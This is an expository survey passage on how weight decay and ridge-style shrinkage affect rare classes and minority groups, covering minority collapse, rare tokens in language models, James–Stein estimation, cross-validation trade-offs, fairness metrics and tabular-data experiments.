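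Fang and colleagues observed minority collapse with ordinary weight decay on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. In one network, raising the decay from 0.0005 to 0.005 made the collapse happen at a lower level of imbalance. But at the usual strength, collapse sometimes required extreme imbalance. In ResNet-18 with seven common classes, the rare classes' weights merged only when the imbalance ratio R reached 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which left one or two images in each rare class.

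Minority collapse is an exception to the rule that overparameterised networks can fit every training example. A collapsed network gives all the rare classes the same score, so it must misclassify some of their training examples. The overall training error stays close to zero because these examples are such a small share of the data.

Fang and colleagues also measured accuracy on new images after training networks on FashionMNIST with six images for each rare class and 6,000 for each common one. Accuracy on the rare classes ranged from 6% to 34%, depending on the network and the number of rare classes. Repeating the rare images during training raised it from 20% to 57% in one case but only from 5.5% to 8.1% in another, even at the best of four repetition rates. These experiments varied the balance between classes and kept weight decay fixed, so they do not show how much of the low accuracy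 came from weight decay.

### Rare words in language models

A language model has far more classes than these image networks, because it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and every token in its vocabulary is a class. Most of these classes are rare. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) tested how weight decay affects them.

They trained four models, with between 270 million and 3 billion parameters, on IMDB film reviews, using a vocabulary of 32,005 tokens. They compared two versions of the training loss. The average loss counts every occurrence of a token equally, so common tokens dominate it. The token-balanced loss averages over the occurrences of each token and then across the distinct tokens, so a token that appears twice counts as much as one that appears 50,000 times.

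| Weight decay | Average training loss | Token-balanced training loss | Token-balanced accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

As weight decay rose from 0 to 1, the average loss increased by a third and the token-balanced loss by almost 150%. When Pinto and colleagues separated tokens by frequency, the loss hardly changed on the most common tokens but rose sharply on those that appeared only one to three times. All four models showed this pattern.

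Most of the increase in loss came at high levels of decay. At a decay of 0.1, the average loss was 2% higher than without decay, and the token-balanced loss was 6% higher. As the token-balanced loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163, the typical probability of the right token fell from about 94% to 85%. The right token nearly always remained the most probable, so the models did not make many more mistakes.

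Pinto and colleagues explain their results with a variant of the simplified last-layer model. In this variant, a network ignores any token whose frequency falls below a threshold almost identical to Dang and colleagues', so stronger decay makes it ignore more tokens. This explanation fits the direction of the results better than their size, because a model that ignored many rare tokens would be unlikely to reach the 98.7% accuracy seen at the strongest decay in the table. The theory also requires at least as many features as vocabulary tokens, and these models have far fewer.

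A more serious limit is that the experiment measured only training loss. The average loss of about 0.05 is so low that the models must have largely memorised the reviews. By comparison, the models in Chung and Kim (2025), *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, had losses of around 3.1 per word on unseen text. A penalty that prevents memorisation will raise the training loss on rare tokens whether or not it harms predictions on new text. If Feldman's argument about memorisation is right, some of the memorisation that the penalty prevented would probably have been useful and some would not, and the only way to tell which mattered more is to test the models on held-out text.

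Large language models also usually train on each piece of text about once. Pinto and colleagues note that training and held-out losses then stay close, and that weight decay can even lower the average training loss. Their results from repeated training on film reviews may therefore not carry over to ordinary pre-training.

Rare tokens are not social groups either, since a rare token might be an actor's surname, a misspelling or part of a technical term. Pinto and colleagues suggest that favouring common tokens favours the language of majority groups, but they did not compare texts by or about different groups of people.

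Chung and Kim's results show that an average can hide harm to rare words on new text. When they enlarged the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens, the overall held-out loss fell from 3.18 to 3.14, while the loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.2 to 13.4. The 2,500 most common words accounted for about three-quarters of the total loss. Weight decay stayed at 0.1 throughout, so the larger vocabulary caused the change, but a developer who chose weight decay by average loss could miss a similar harm.

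### When weight decay helps rare classes

Research on long-tailed image recognition suggests the opposite. A long-tailed dataset has a few classes with many examples and many classes with few. In *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing*, Alshammari, Wang and colleagues (2022) used several such datasets, including a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest. They judged models by accuracy averaged over classes, so each class counted equally.

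With a weight decay of 0.0002, a setting they found in earlier studies' code, a network trained on average loss reached 38.3% accuracy. Tuning the weight decay alone raised this to 46.1%. They then retrained only the network's last layer, using weight decay again, a cap on the size of each class's output weights, and a loss that gave rare classes more weight. Accuracy rose to 53.4%, compared with the 52.0% they report for the best earlier method. The first gain, of almost 8 percentage points, is the clearer evidence for weight decay, but because accuracy is averaged over 100 classes, it is unclear how much of that gain came from the rarest.

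Alshammari and colleagues argue that common classes develop larger output weights during training, so the network predicts them too often. Weight decay shrinks the largest weights the most, which leaves the classes more evenly matched. They found that the weights became more balanced, both in the last layer and in the layers below it.

Dang and colleagues' formulas imply the opposite. If the two penalties both equal λ, the squared lengths of the output weights of two classes, i and j, have the ratio

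(√n_i − n·λ)/(√n_j − n·λ).

For classes with 10,000 and 400 examples, this ratio is close to 5 when the penalty is very weak and rises to 9 when n·λ is 10. Stronger decay makes the weights less balanced, until the rarer class's weights vanish.

The results may conflict because they describe different stages of training. The formulas describe a network that has reached the best possible solution, while Alshammari and colleagues tracked weights that were still growing, with those of common classes growing fastest. Weight decay can stop the large weights from growing while the small ones catch up. It may also help by improving the features, which the simplified model does not learn from images.

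Researchers also disagree about whether models do badly on rare classes because they under-fit them or over-fit them. Zhang, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Why Not Hyperparameter-Friendly Optimisation?*, cite five papers for under-fitting and four for over-fitting. They side with the first group because rare classes have small output weights. If a class's weights shrink to a fraction α of their length, the model's implied distribution of features for that class is raised to the power α and rescaled. As α approaches zero, all features become equally likely, so the model has learned almost nothing about what the class looks like.

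Small output weights therefore describe a class only vaguely, but they don't rule out over-fitting. A network can have small output weights for a rare class, classify all of that class's training images correctly and still fail on new ones. To distinguish under-fitting from over-fitting, researchers have to compare each class's errors on training data with its errors on new data. Zhang and colleagues also report that results in this field depend heavily on regularisation settings, so studies that used different settings may have observed different problems.

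The findings would be consistent if error on rare classes in new data first falls and then rises as weight decay increases. Alshammari and colleagues started from very weak decay, where a network can over-fit its few examples of rare classes and let common classes dominate. Minority collapse occurs when decay is strong relative to the degree of imbalance. Pinto and colleagues' models may be on either side of the point where error starts to rise, since that point cannot be determined from training loss.

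A direct test would be to train the same network at many levels of weight decay, each time until the weights settle, and record training and held-out loss separately for classes or words of different frequencies. This would show whether rare classes are under-fitted or over-fitted at each level, and whether they do best with less decay than is best for average performance. If they do, a developer who tunes weight decay for average performance will set it too high for them.

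## Choosing the penalty: average accuracy against subgroup accuracy

A developer usually sets one penalty strength, λ, for a whole model, but the best strength for each coefficient depends on the size of its true effect. A penalty that suits most coefficients can therefore be far too strong for a small group that differs greatly from everyone else. The usual ways of choosing λ average over all coefficients or all people, so the developer can easily miss the problem.

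### When shrinkage helps a small group

Most of the earlier calculations left out the noise in the observed difference between the groups. Let β be the true difference between the minority and everyone else, and let σ² be the variance of individual outcomes within each group. The observed difference d is right on average and has a variance of σ²/m. Ridge keeps the fraction m/(m + λ) of it, so the expected squared error of the ridge estimate is

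(λ²·β² + m·σ²)/(m + λ)².

The term with β² comes from bias and the term with σ² from variance. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best penalty strength:

λ = σ²/β².

This does not depend on the size of the group. Without a penalty, the expected squared error is σ²/m, and comparing the two errors shows that ridge does better when

β² < σ²·(2/λ + 1/m).

Suppose individual outcomes in the running example vary more than before, with a standard deviation σ of 20 points. With λ = 100 and m = 99, shrinkage helps if the true difference is smaller than about 3.5 points. If the difference is 2 points, the penalty halves the expected squared error, from 4.0 to 2.0, and no other value of λ would do better. If the difference is 10 points, the penalty raises the error from 4.0 to 26.3. The best λ would then be 4, which would lower the error only to 3.9.

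The next table gives the expected squared error of the estimated effect for groups of different sizes, again with σ = 20.

| Group's share | No penalty | λ = 100, true effect 2 | λ = 100, true effect 10 | Shrinkage helps if the effect is below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 40.0 | 3.6 | 83.0 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 26.3 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.36 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.9 |

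Shrinkage helps a tiny group over a wider range of effects than a large one, because the tiny group's unpenalised estimate is poor. But when the penalty does harm, it harms a small group much more. For a 10-point effect, the penalty adds 43 to the squared error for the group of ten people and only 0.14 for the group that makes up half the population.

The developer does not know β, and the data may not show whether shrinkage will help. For the 1% minority, the observed difference has a standard deviation of 2 points. An observed difference of 4 points could easily come from a true difference of 2, in which case the penalty would make the estimate more accurate, or from a true difference of 6, in which case it would make the estimate less accurate.

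### The Bayesian case for shrinkage

In the Bayesian interpretation of ridge, setting λ = 100 when σ = 20 means expecting effects with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose a developer estimates the differences of many groups, each with m = 99, and the true differences follow a normal distribution with that spread. Ridge then has the lowest possible average squared error, 2.0 compared with 4.0 without the penalty. But for the roughly 8% of groups whose true difference exceeds 3.5 points in either direction, ridge has a higher expected squared error than the unpenalised estimate.

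Shrinkage can also be justified without assuming how the effects are distributed. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* explains a theorem that Willard James and Charles Stein proved in 1961. If someone estimates three or more effects from equally noisy data, shrinking them all by an amount calculated from the data lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true effects are. (The theorem assumes independent, normally distributed noise.)

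The guarantee applies to the total error, so shrinkage can still make individual estimates worse. The chapter reports a simulation with ten effects, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Nine lay between −0.8 and 1.9, and the tenth was 4.0. Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 10.1 to 8.1 and improved the estimates of the first nine effects, but it nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

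Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested shrinkage on 18 baseball players. They used each player's success rate over his first 45 attempts at hitting in the 1970 season to predict his rate for the rest of the season. Shrinking the early rates towards their average cut the total squared error by 71% and gave better predictions for 15 of the 18 players. One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, a star who had succeeded in 40.0% of his early attempts. The shrunk prediction for him was 29.0%, and he went on to hit 34.6%, so the prediction was too low by about as much as his early rate was too high.

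The method shrinks estimates from small samples the most. Efron and Morris also studied rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. In one city the observed rate was 29% above the expected rate, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and they shrank this excess to 3.5%. In another the excess was 21%, with a standard deviation of only 4 points, and they shrank it to 19%. Both adjustments are reasonable if the cities are broadly similar. But if the first city had a serious outbreak, the shrunken estimate would have hidden most of it.

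Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, warn that methods of this kind can do well overall and still "fail spectacularly for some subpopulations or individuals". Efron and Morris proposed one remedy in 1971, compromising between the Bayesian estimate and the unshrunk one. Their "limited translation" rule caps how far shrinkage can move an estimate. In Koenker and Gu's formula, the rule multiplies small observed effects by a fixed fraction, as ridge does, and subtracts a fixed amount from large ones, as the lasso does.

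In the running example, a cap of one standard deviation would stop the penalty from moving the minority's estimate by more than 2 points. An observed difference of 10 points would become 8 instead of 5. If the true difference were 10 points, the expected squared error would fall from 26 to about 8, but if it were 2 points, the error would rise only from 2.0 to 2.2.

For the baseball players, Efron and Morris calculated that full shrinkage could make the expected squared error for a single player 4.6 times as large as it would be without shrinkage. Capping the shrinkage reduced this to 1.5 times and kept 80% of the overall gain. It also moved the prediction for Clemente to 35.1%, close to his actual 34.6%. But it worsened the prediction for Thurman Munson, which fell from 24.4% to 21.8%. Munson started at 17.8% and then hit 31.6%. Clemente's early record reflected unusual ability, while Munson's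 was mostly bad luck, and 45 attempts were too few to tell the difference. A developer with only a few records from a small group has the same difficulty.

The Bayesian defence also assumes that the group's effect is typical of the effects that share its penalty. The textbook chapter calls this the question of "Which others?" A minority term may share its penalty with coefficients for age, income and hundreds of other features, whose effects are weak evidence of how much the minority differs. Even if the assumption holds, a group that really is unusual gets poor predictions every time someone uses the model, and better estimates for other groups do not compensate it.

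### Why cross-validation can choose too strong a penalty

Cross-validation normally selects the λ with the best average result. Suppose a stronger penalty reduces accuracy by 20 percentage points for a minority group that makes up 1% of the population and raises it by 0.3 points for everyone else. Overall accuracy rises by about 0.1 points (0.99 × 0.3 − 0.01 × 20), so cross-validation will select the stronger penalty. In a population of 10,000, 20 members of the minority lose a correct prediction and about 30 other people gain one.

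The majority can gain because the same penalty also reduces noise in the rest of the model. Suppose the model in the running example has 24 more features that don't affect the outcome, each present in an unrelated 1% of the population. The average squared effect of the 25 features is then 100/25 = 4. The λ that minimises their average squared error is σ² divided by this figure, or 400/4 = 100. That setting halves the average squared error of the 25 coefficients, from 4.0 to 2.0, but raises the minority's from 4.0 to 26.3. The mean squared error of the predictions falls from about 401.0 to 400.5. Cross-validation would be working correctly if it chose this penalty, because the penalty minimises average error.

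Some developers go further and pick the strongest penalty whose cross-validated accuracy is within one standard error of the best. With 10,000 people and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is roughly 0.4 points. A developer following this rule could therefore choose a penalty that lowers accuracy for the minority by 20 points, even if nobody else gained, because overall accuracy would fall by only 0.2 points.

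The choice of λ depends on how much weight the developer gives to each group. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a single linear model that has to serve two groups, a common situation in the United States because lending and employment law discourages separate models. They minimise

w·R₁ + (1 − w)·R₂,

where R₁ and R₂ are the groups' expected losses and w is the weight on the first group. Varying w from 0 to 1 traces out the best available compromises between the groups. Average-loss training sets w to the group's share of the population, and a common alternative gives both groups equal weight.

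In the accuracy example, ordinary cross-validation gives the minority a weight of 1%. The weaker penalty becomes the better choice once that weight exceeds about 1.5%, so counting each minority member about one and a half times would reverse the decision. A developer who thinks of λ as a purely technical setting may not realise that it depends on a judgement about how much weight to give the minority.

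Fallah and colleagues also found that limited data can raise one group's error much more than the other's, so the trained model may have a different balance from the one the developer chose. Their models have no penalty, but adding one on the features that distinguish the groups would probably shift the balance further.

### Closer predictions and larger errors

Whether a stronger penalty makes a model fairer depends on the fairness measure. Some measures, often called statistical parity or independence, compare the predictions that the groups receive, while others compare the groups' errors. In the running example, a stronger penalty narrows the gap in predictions but widens the gap in errors. The table assumes that the observed difference is exactly 10 points and that noise is equal in both groups.

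| λ | Gap between the groups' predictions | Minority's average shortfall | Gap between the groups' mean squared errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 81.1 |
| No minority term | 0 | 9.9 | 98.0 |

If the outcome were a person's need for medical care, the most heavily penalised model would underestimate the minority's need by 9.9 points. An auditor who looked only at the gap in predictions would still conclude that this model was the fairest.

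Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, proved that this conflict does not depend on the type of model. Let D be the distance between the two groups' distributions of outcomes, and let D′ be the distance between their distributions of predictions. They use the Wasserstein distance, which equals the difference in averages when two distributions have the same shape. If D′ is smaller than D, the groups' mean squared errors must add up to at least

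½·(D − D′)².

With λ = 100, the distance falls from 10 to about 5, so the two groups' errors must add up to at least 12.6. The actual sum would be about 25 even if outcomes had no noise, and nearly all of it would come from the minority. For the whole population, the theorem guarantees only that the mean squared error is at least 0.13, because it multiplies the bound by the smaller group's share. A developer could therefore move the groups' predictions much closer together with little visible effect on overall error.

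Equal errors across groups are not evidence that a model has learned either group's pattern. Chi and colleagues point out that a model predicting one constant for everyone has equal errors in two groups whose outcomes have the same mean and variance. A penalty strong enough to remove every feature would therefore close the gap between such groups, but the model would be useless for both.

### Calibration within groups

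Calibration is another way to judge a penalty. Scores are calibrated for a group if members who receive the same score have an average outcome equal to that score. For example, 30% of the members who receive a score of 30% should have a positive outcome.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that a model with low enough loss must be close to calibrated for each group, even if nobody asked for this during training. "Unconstrained" here means that training has no fairness constraint, so the result also covers regularised models. They compare the model with an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities given each person's features and group. Let E be the model's expected loss minus the ideal predictor's. For squared loss, the average calibration gap over the whole population is at most 4√E, and for a group with share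 q it is at most

2√(E/q).

The limit for a 1% group is therefore ten times as loose as it would be if the group made up the whole population. Liu and colleagues also constructed cases in which no learning method can make the gap shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of group members.

The earlier logistic example shows how little the guarantee may protect a small group. In that example, 60% of the minority had a positive outcome, but a penalty of λ = 10 reduced their predicted probability to 42%. The calibration gap is 18 percentage points for the minority but only 0.4 points on average over the whole population. The excess loss E is 0.00034, which is small enough to overlook, yet the theorem would allow a gap of up to 37 points for a group of this size.

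Excess loss has three sources: estimation error from limited data, restrictions on the model, and information about the group that the features do not contain. A stronger penalty generally reduces estimation error but increases the loss from restricting the model. Beyond some strength, the increase outweighs the reduction, and both the average loss and the guarantee get worse.

Liu and colleagues tested logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the Adult census data. Stronger regularisation raised both the test loss and the sufficiency gap, which measures how much a person's group still reveals about the outcome once the score is known. Removing features had the same effect. In that experiment, choosing the penalty for its average loss would also have kept the sufficiency gap small, which supports ordinary tuning. But the sufficiency gap is itself an average over everyone, so it could stay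 small while scores were badly wrong for a group that makes up 1% of the population.

It can even be zero for a badly calibrated model. In the logistic example, everyone with a score of 42% belongs to the minority and everyone with a score of 10.2% belongs to the majority. The score already reveals a person's group, so knowing the group adds no information, even though the minority's score is 18 percentage points too low.

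Separation, another common criterion, requires people with the same outcome to receive the same scores on average in both groups. Liu and colleagues proved that a model close to the ideal predictor must violate separation if the groups have different rates of positive outcomes and the outcomes are not perfectly predictable. In their Adult experiment, more training data reduced the sufficiency gap but not the separation gap. The penalty in the logistic example moves the two groups' scores closer together, which improves separation but worsens calibration. A developer who tunes λ to satisfy separation could therefore deliberately under-fit the minority.

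### Comparing shared and separate models

A group may have high error because it is hard to predict or because it shares a model with other groups. Subramonian and colleagues try to isolate the effect of sharing by dividing the gap in test error between groups under a shared model by the gap when each group has its own model.

They studied ridge regression after a random projection, which replaces the original features with fixed random combinations of them. The number of combinations sets the number of parameters, so the model works as a simplified neural network whose size they can vary. When they varied the penalty, they used 400 training examples, 300 original features and two groups of equal size.

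Model size reversed the effect of the penalty. In overparameterised models, those with more parameters than training examples, the ratio was generally above 1, and it rose as the penalty weakened until it levelled off. In models with fewer parameters than examples, the ratio was generally below 1 and fell as the penalty weakened. When the numbers of parameters and examples were close, weakening the penalty took the ratio below 1 and then above it. A stronger penalty can therefore limit the harm from sharing in a large model but remove a benefit in a small one. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that large models may find shortcuts that work better for one group than for the other.

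At any model size, a very strong penalty brought the ratio close to 1, but this can happen even when the models under-fit badly. Under their error formula, as λ grows, every prediction approaches zero and each group's error approaches the average square of its true signal. In one of their data settings, these limits are 1 for the first group and 3 for the second, so the gap approaches 2 under both the shared and the separate models, and the ratio approaches 1. At that limit, neither kind of model has learned anything, and the second group's error is three times the first group's.

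This limit depends on penalising every coefficient in a model with no intercept. The running example has an unpenalised intercept, so it behaves differently. With separate models, each group has its own intercept, which can match the group's average outcome however strong the penalty is. The shared model has one intercept and distinguishes the groups only through the minority term. With σ = 20, the ratio is 1 without a penalty, about 6.5 at λ = 100 and about 25 once the penalty has removed the minority term. A ratio of 1 can therefore come from a model that fits both groups as well as separate models would, or from a model that fits neither group.

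The ratio can also be large when the gap is small, because its denominator may be close to zero. For one special case with almost no regularisation, Subramonian and colleagues derived a ratio of

c/|c − 1|,

where c is the second group's label noise divided by the first group's. At c = 2 the ratio is 2, and at c = 1.1 it is 11. Yet if the first group's noise stays the same, the shared model's gap is smaller at c = 1.1 than at c = 2. The ratio rises because separate models would have had almost no gap.

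They also trained a small image network on handwritten digits coloured red or green at random, with wrong labels on 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green. As training went on, the gap grew much larger with separate networks than with a shared one. The shared network could apply what it learned from the cleaner red labels to the green digits, which follow the same pattern. Sharing a model can therefore help a group with poor data if its pattern matches the other group's, but the minority in the running example follows a different pattern from everyone else.

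Subramonian and colleagues recommend choosing λ using both validation error and bias amplification. This requires training three models for each candidate value, one shared and one for each of the two groups, although their theory can narrow the search when the bias amplification ratio only rises or only falls with λ. The ratio is unreliable when one group is small, because a separate model trained on only 100 people may be poor. Its high error would enlarge the ratio's denominator and make the shared model look fairer than it is. A developer would need to compare each group's error across values of λ as well as the ratio.

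## Evidence from tabular data

In experiments on tabular data, such as census returns, loan applications and hospital records, heavily regularised classifiers predict fewer positive outcomes than occur in groups where those outcomes are rare. Under-fitting explains only part of this shortfall, because even an ideal classifier predicts too few positives when the outcome is rare and hard to predict.

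### Census and recidivism records

Cunningham and Delany trained two gradient-boosting classifiers on the Adult census data, one with 5 trees and one with 50. Boosting typically starts from the overall rate of positives, here 24%, and five trees do not move the predictions far from it. The smaller model was 85% accurate and the larger one 86%. But 11% of the women earned more than $50,000, and the 5-tree model predicted this for only 6%, which gives an underestimation score of about 0.55. The 50-tree model also predicted too few high-earning women, but was closer to the actual rate.

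The recidivism data cover 7,214 defendants in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. About 39% of the white defendants reoffended, compared with 48% of the others. Cunningham and Delany compared a decision tree with 30 leaves and one with 1,349. The smaller tree was more accurate on new cases, but it predicted too few reoffenders, especially among white defendants. A prediction of reoffending counts against a defendant, so the underestimation favoured white defendants.

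The larger tree's better score does not show that it was better at predicting which white defendants would reoffend. Suppose nothing in the data helped predict reoffending. A model that labelled a random 39% of white defendants as reoffenders, matching the share who did reoffend, would have a perfect underestimation score of 1 and be correct about 52% of the time. A model that labelled none of them as reoffenders would score 0 and be correct 61% of the time. A tree that fits noise behaves somewhat like the first model.

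### Raising the penalty in a neural network

Cunningham and Delany also ran a more controlled test on two small datasets, one about students' knowledge and one about wholesale customers. They added an artificial group label to each. The group made up 30% of the negative cases in both versions of the test, but its share of the positive cases was 30% in one version and 15% in the other. They then trained a neural network with increasingly strong L2 penalties.

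Strong penalties caused marked underestimation in both versions. The minority group's score was about the same as the overall score when the group was equally common among positives and negatives, but worse when it was scarce among positives. A low rate of positives was therefore enough to put the group at a disadvantage, while being a minority was not enough on its own.

This is good evidence that the penalty caused the underestimation, because the data stayed the same while the penalty rose. A strong penalty pushes every predicted probability towards the overall rate of positives, which was 26% in one dataset and 32% in the other. Both rates are below the usual cut-off of 50%, so with a strong enough penalty the network predicts no positives for anyone. A group that starts with lower probabilities is likely to lose its positive predictions sooner.

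However, the test sets were very small. The stated proportions imply that each contained only about ten positive cases from the scarce group, so changing one prediction would move the group's score by about 0.1. The training set for the knowledge data had only about five such cases.

On the same data, with default settings, decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting showed no underestimation. Nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, logistic regression and a neural network did underestimate, more so for the scarce group. Cunningham and Delany caution that tuning could improve these four considerably, and that constraining the trees could make them underestimate too.

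### Simulated university admissions

Blanzeisky and Cunningham used simulated data to vary the possible causes one at a time. They generated 5,000 university applicants, half from a favoured group and half from a group that faced discrimination. Each applicant had an IQ score and a score on the SAT, an American admissions test. SAT scores depended partly on IQ and group, and admission depended partly on SAT scores, so the favoured group had a higher admission rate. They trained models on 70% of the applicants, tested them on the rest, and took the median result of 20 repetitions.

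Stronger regularisation worsened underestimation in decision trees, gradient boosting, neural networks and logistic regression, the four classifiers in which it was varied. Underestimation was also worst when few applicants were admitted and the discriminated group was very poorly represented. The two groups were the same size in the original simulation, so the regularisation results again reflect a low rate of positives rather than a small group.

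They then added random noise to the features and tuned seven classifiers at each noise level. Underestimation increased with the noise. They argue that this happens because noisy data need simpler models, which under-fit the rarer outcome. But noise also makes the outcome harder to predict, which alone can increase underestimation.

Another finding suggests that regularisation was not the whole cause of the underestimation. When Blanzeisky and Cunningham took underestimation into account while tuning the classifiers, it improved by only 2%, less than when they added synthetic examples. If the penalty had caused most of the underestimation, tuning should have achieved more, provided the search included weak enough penalties.

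### Why a score below 1 does not prove under-fitting

A perfectly calibrated model can also have a low underestimation score. Imagine 1,000 women, of whom 110 earn more than $50,000, and suppose that the available features can sort them into only three sets:

| Women | Predicted probability of high income | Actual high earners | Predicted high earners at a 50% cut-off |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 75% | 45 | 60 |
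| 140 | 30% | 42 | 0 |
| 800 | 3% | 23 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 11% on average | 110 | 60 |

The model's probabilities are all correct, and no other cut-off would give more correct answers. But the model predicts a high income for 6% of the women, when 11% have one, because the cut-off turns a 30% chance of a high income into a "no". The figures were the same for the five-tree model on the Adult data.

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how large this effect is in a simple case. They assumed that the features of the positive and negative cases follow normal distributions with the same spread, whose averages lie D standard deviations apart. If a fraction p of cases are positive and L = ln((1 − p)/p), the best possible classifier predicts a positive for a fraction

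p·Φ(D/2 − L/D) + (1 − p)·Φ(−D/2 − L/D)

of cases, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Dividing by p gives the underestimation score. The next table applies this to two groups with the same rates of high income as the men and women in the Adult data.

| Distance D | Score for a group with 30% positives | Score for a group with 11% positives |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
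| 2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

No model in this table under-fits, but the score is always lower for the group with fewer positives. The score also falls steeply as the classes become harder to tell apart, and adding noise makes them harder to tell apart. Blanzeisky and Cunningham's noise experiment therefore cannot distinguish under-fitting from the behaviour of an ideal classifier.

The same problem affects the artificial groups in Cunningham and Delany's test. Being in the scarce group halves the odds of a positive outcome, so a good classifier should predict lower probabilities for its members, and fewer of them will pass the cut-off. The group's lower score at a single penalty setting is therefore weak evidence of under-fitting, but the change in its score as the penalty rises is still informative.

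Leino and colleagues found that too little data can also bias predictions towards one class. They simulated two equally common classes with many weakly informative features, most of which pointed towards the same class. Logistic regression trained by stochastic gradient descent gave these features too much weight and over-predicted that class, although an ideal classifier would have predicted both equally often. The bias shrank as the training set grew. On real data, removing weak features reduced this bias without harming accuracy, so a more constrained model may do better here.

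### How to separate the two causes

Adding up predicted probabilities instead of counting positive predictions avoids the effect of the cut-off. In the example of 1,000 women, the calibrated model's probabilities add up to 110, which is the number of high earners, so the ratio of predicted to actual is 1. In the earlier logistic example, where a penalty of λ = 10 shrank the minority's effect, the probabilities add up to 41.6 when the true number is 60, a ratio of 0.69.

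A correct total is not sufficient, since a model that gave every woman a probability of 11% would also get the total right. The experimenter should measure each group's average loss on held-out data while changing only the penalty strength. The noise in the group's outcomes stays the same, so it cannot explain a change in loss. If a group's loss is lowest at a weaker penalty than the one that minimises loss for the whole population, the population-wide penalty under-fits that group. This test requires enough held-out members of the group to locate the minimum, and preferably several training sets.

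Simulated data allow a more direct check. Because the experimenter knows the true probabilities, they can calculate the ideal classifier's underestimation score at each noise level. The gap between that score and 1 is the shortfall that even an ideal classifier would have, and any further shortfall comes from the trained model. Blanzeisky and Cunningham simulated their applicants, so they could have made this comparison.

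### How much tuning changes the result

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) ran the largest comparison of settings on tabular data in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*. They trained more than 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, and divided the people or communities in each dataset into four groups by two attributes, usually race and sex. The table compares XGBoost's default settings with the best results from a search of 1,944 configurations. The best overall result and the best worst-group result may come from different configurations.

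| Task | Records | Overall accuracy, default → best | Worst-group accuracy, default → best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Income (recent census survey) | 499,350 | 82.5% → 82.4% | 79.7% → 79.6% |
| Public health insurance | 341,487 | 78.8% → 79.0% | 73.5% → 74.4% |
| Diabetes | 175,745 | 89.3% → 89.9% | 83.3% → 86.8% |
| Student grades | 169,032 | 74.8% → 74.8% | 72.8% → 73.6% |
| Income (Adult) | 48,845 | 87.2% → 87.5% | 83.4% → 83.6% |
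| Recidivism | 7,215 | 69.8% → 72.5% | 65.4% → 71.1% |
| Crime in communities | 1,994 | 85.4% → 89.4% | 75.4% → 83.6% |
| German credit risk | 1,000 | 73.0% → 88.0% | 55.0% → 81.8% |

On six of the eight datasets, tuning raised worst-group accuracy by more than it raised overall accuracy. The gains were mostly small on the large datasets and very large on the credit data. But the credit test set contained only 100 people in four groups. With so few people, the best of nearly 2,000 results will be high partly by luck. The 3.5-point gain on the diabetes data is more convincing.

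Across all datasets and models, the median correlation between overall and worst-group accuracy was 0.87. Gardner and colleagues conclude that choosing a model by its overall accuracy will usually also give good worst-group accuracy. This is the best evidence in favour of ordinary tuning, but it is weaker than it looks because the searches included some very poor settings. Those settings are bad for every group, which raises the correlation, whereas a developer chooses among settings that are all fairly good. The XGBoost search also varied tree depth, learning rate and several other restraints together, so it does not isolate the effect of any one of them, and it did not vary the L2 penalty.

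Worst-group accuracy can also fail to reflect the harm that Cunningham and Delany measured. A model that predicted a low income for every woman in the Adult data would be right about 89% of them, which is higher than the best worst-group accuracy in the table, 83.6%, even though it would misclassify every high-earning woman.

Stronger regularisation can even look like a remedy when disparity is measured as the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020) tested random settings of four kinds of model on the Adult, German credit and recidivism data. The settings that controlled regularisation tended to have the largest effect on this gap. Maximum tree depth had the most effect in random forests, and penalty strength had the most in linear models. On the recidivism data, one random forest had a gap of 13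 percentage points, while another had a gap of 4 points and was only 2 points less accurate.

Perrone and colleagues suggest that regularisation shrinks the weight on the sensitive attribute and on features correlated with it. In one of their experiments on the Adult data, random search met a strict limit on the gap in predictions between groups only with a model that was no more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone. A smaller gap may therefore come from the same under-fitting that lowers the underestimation score.

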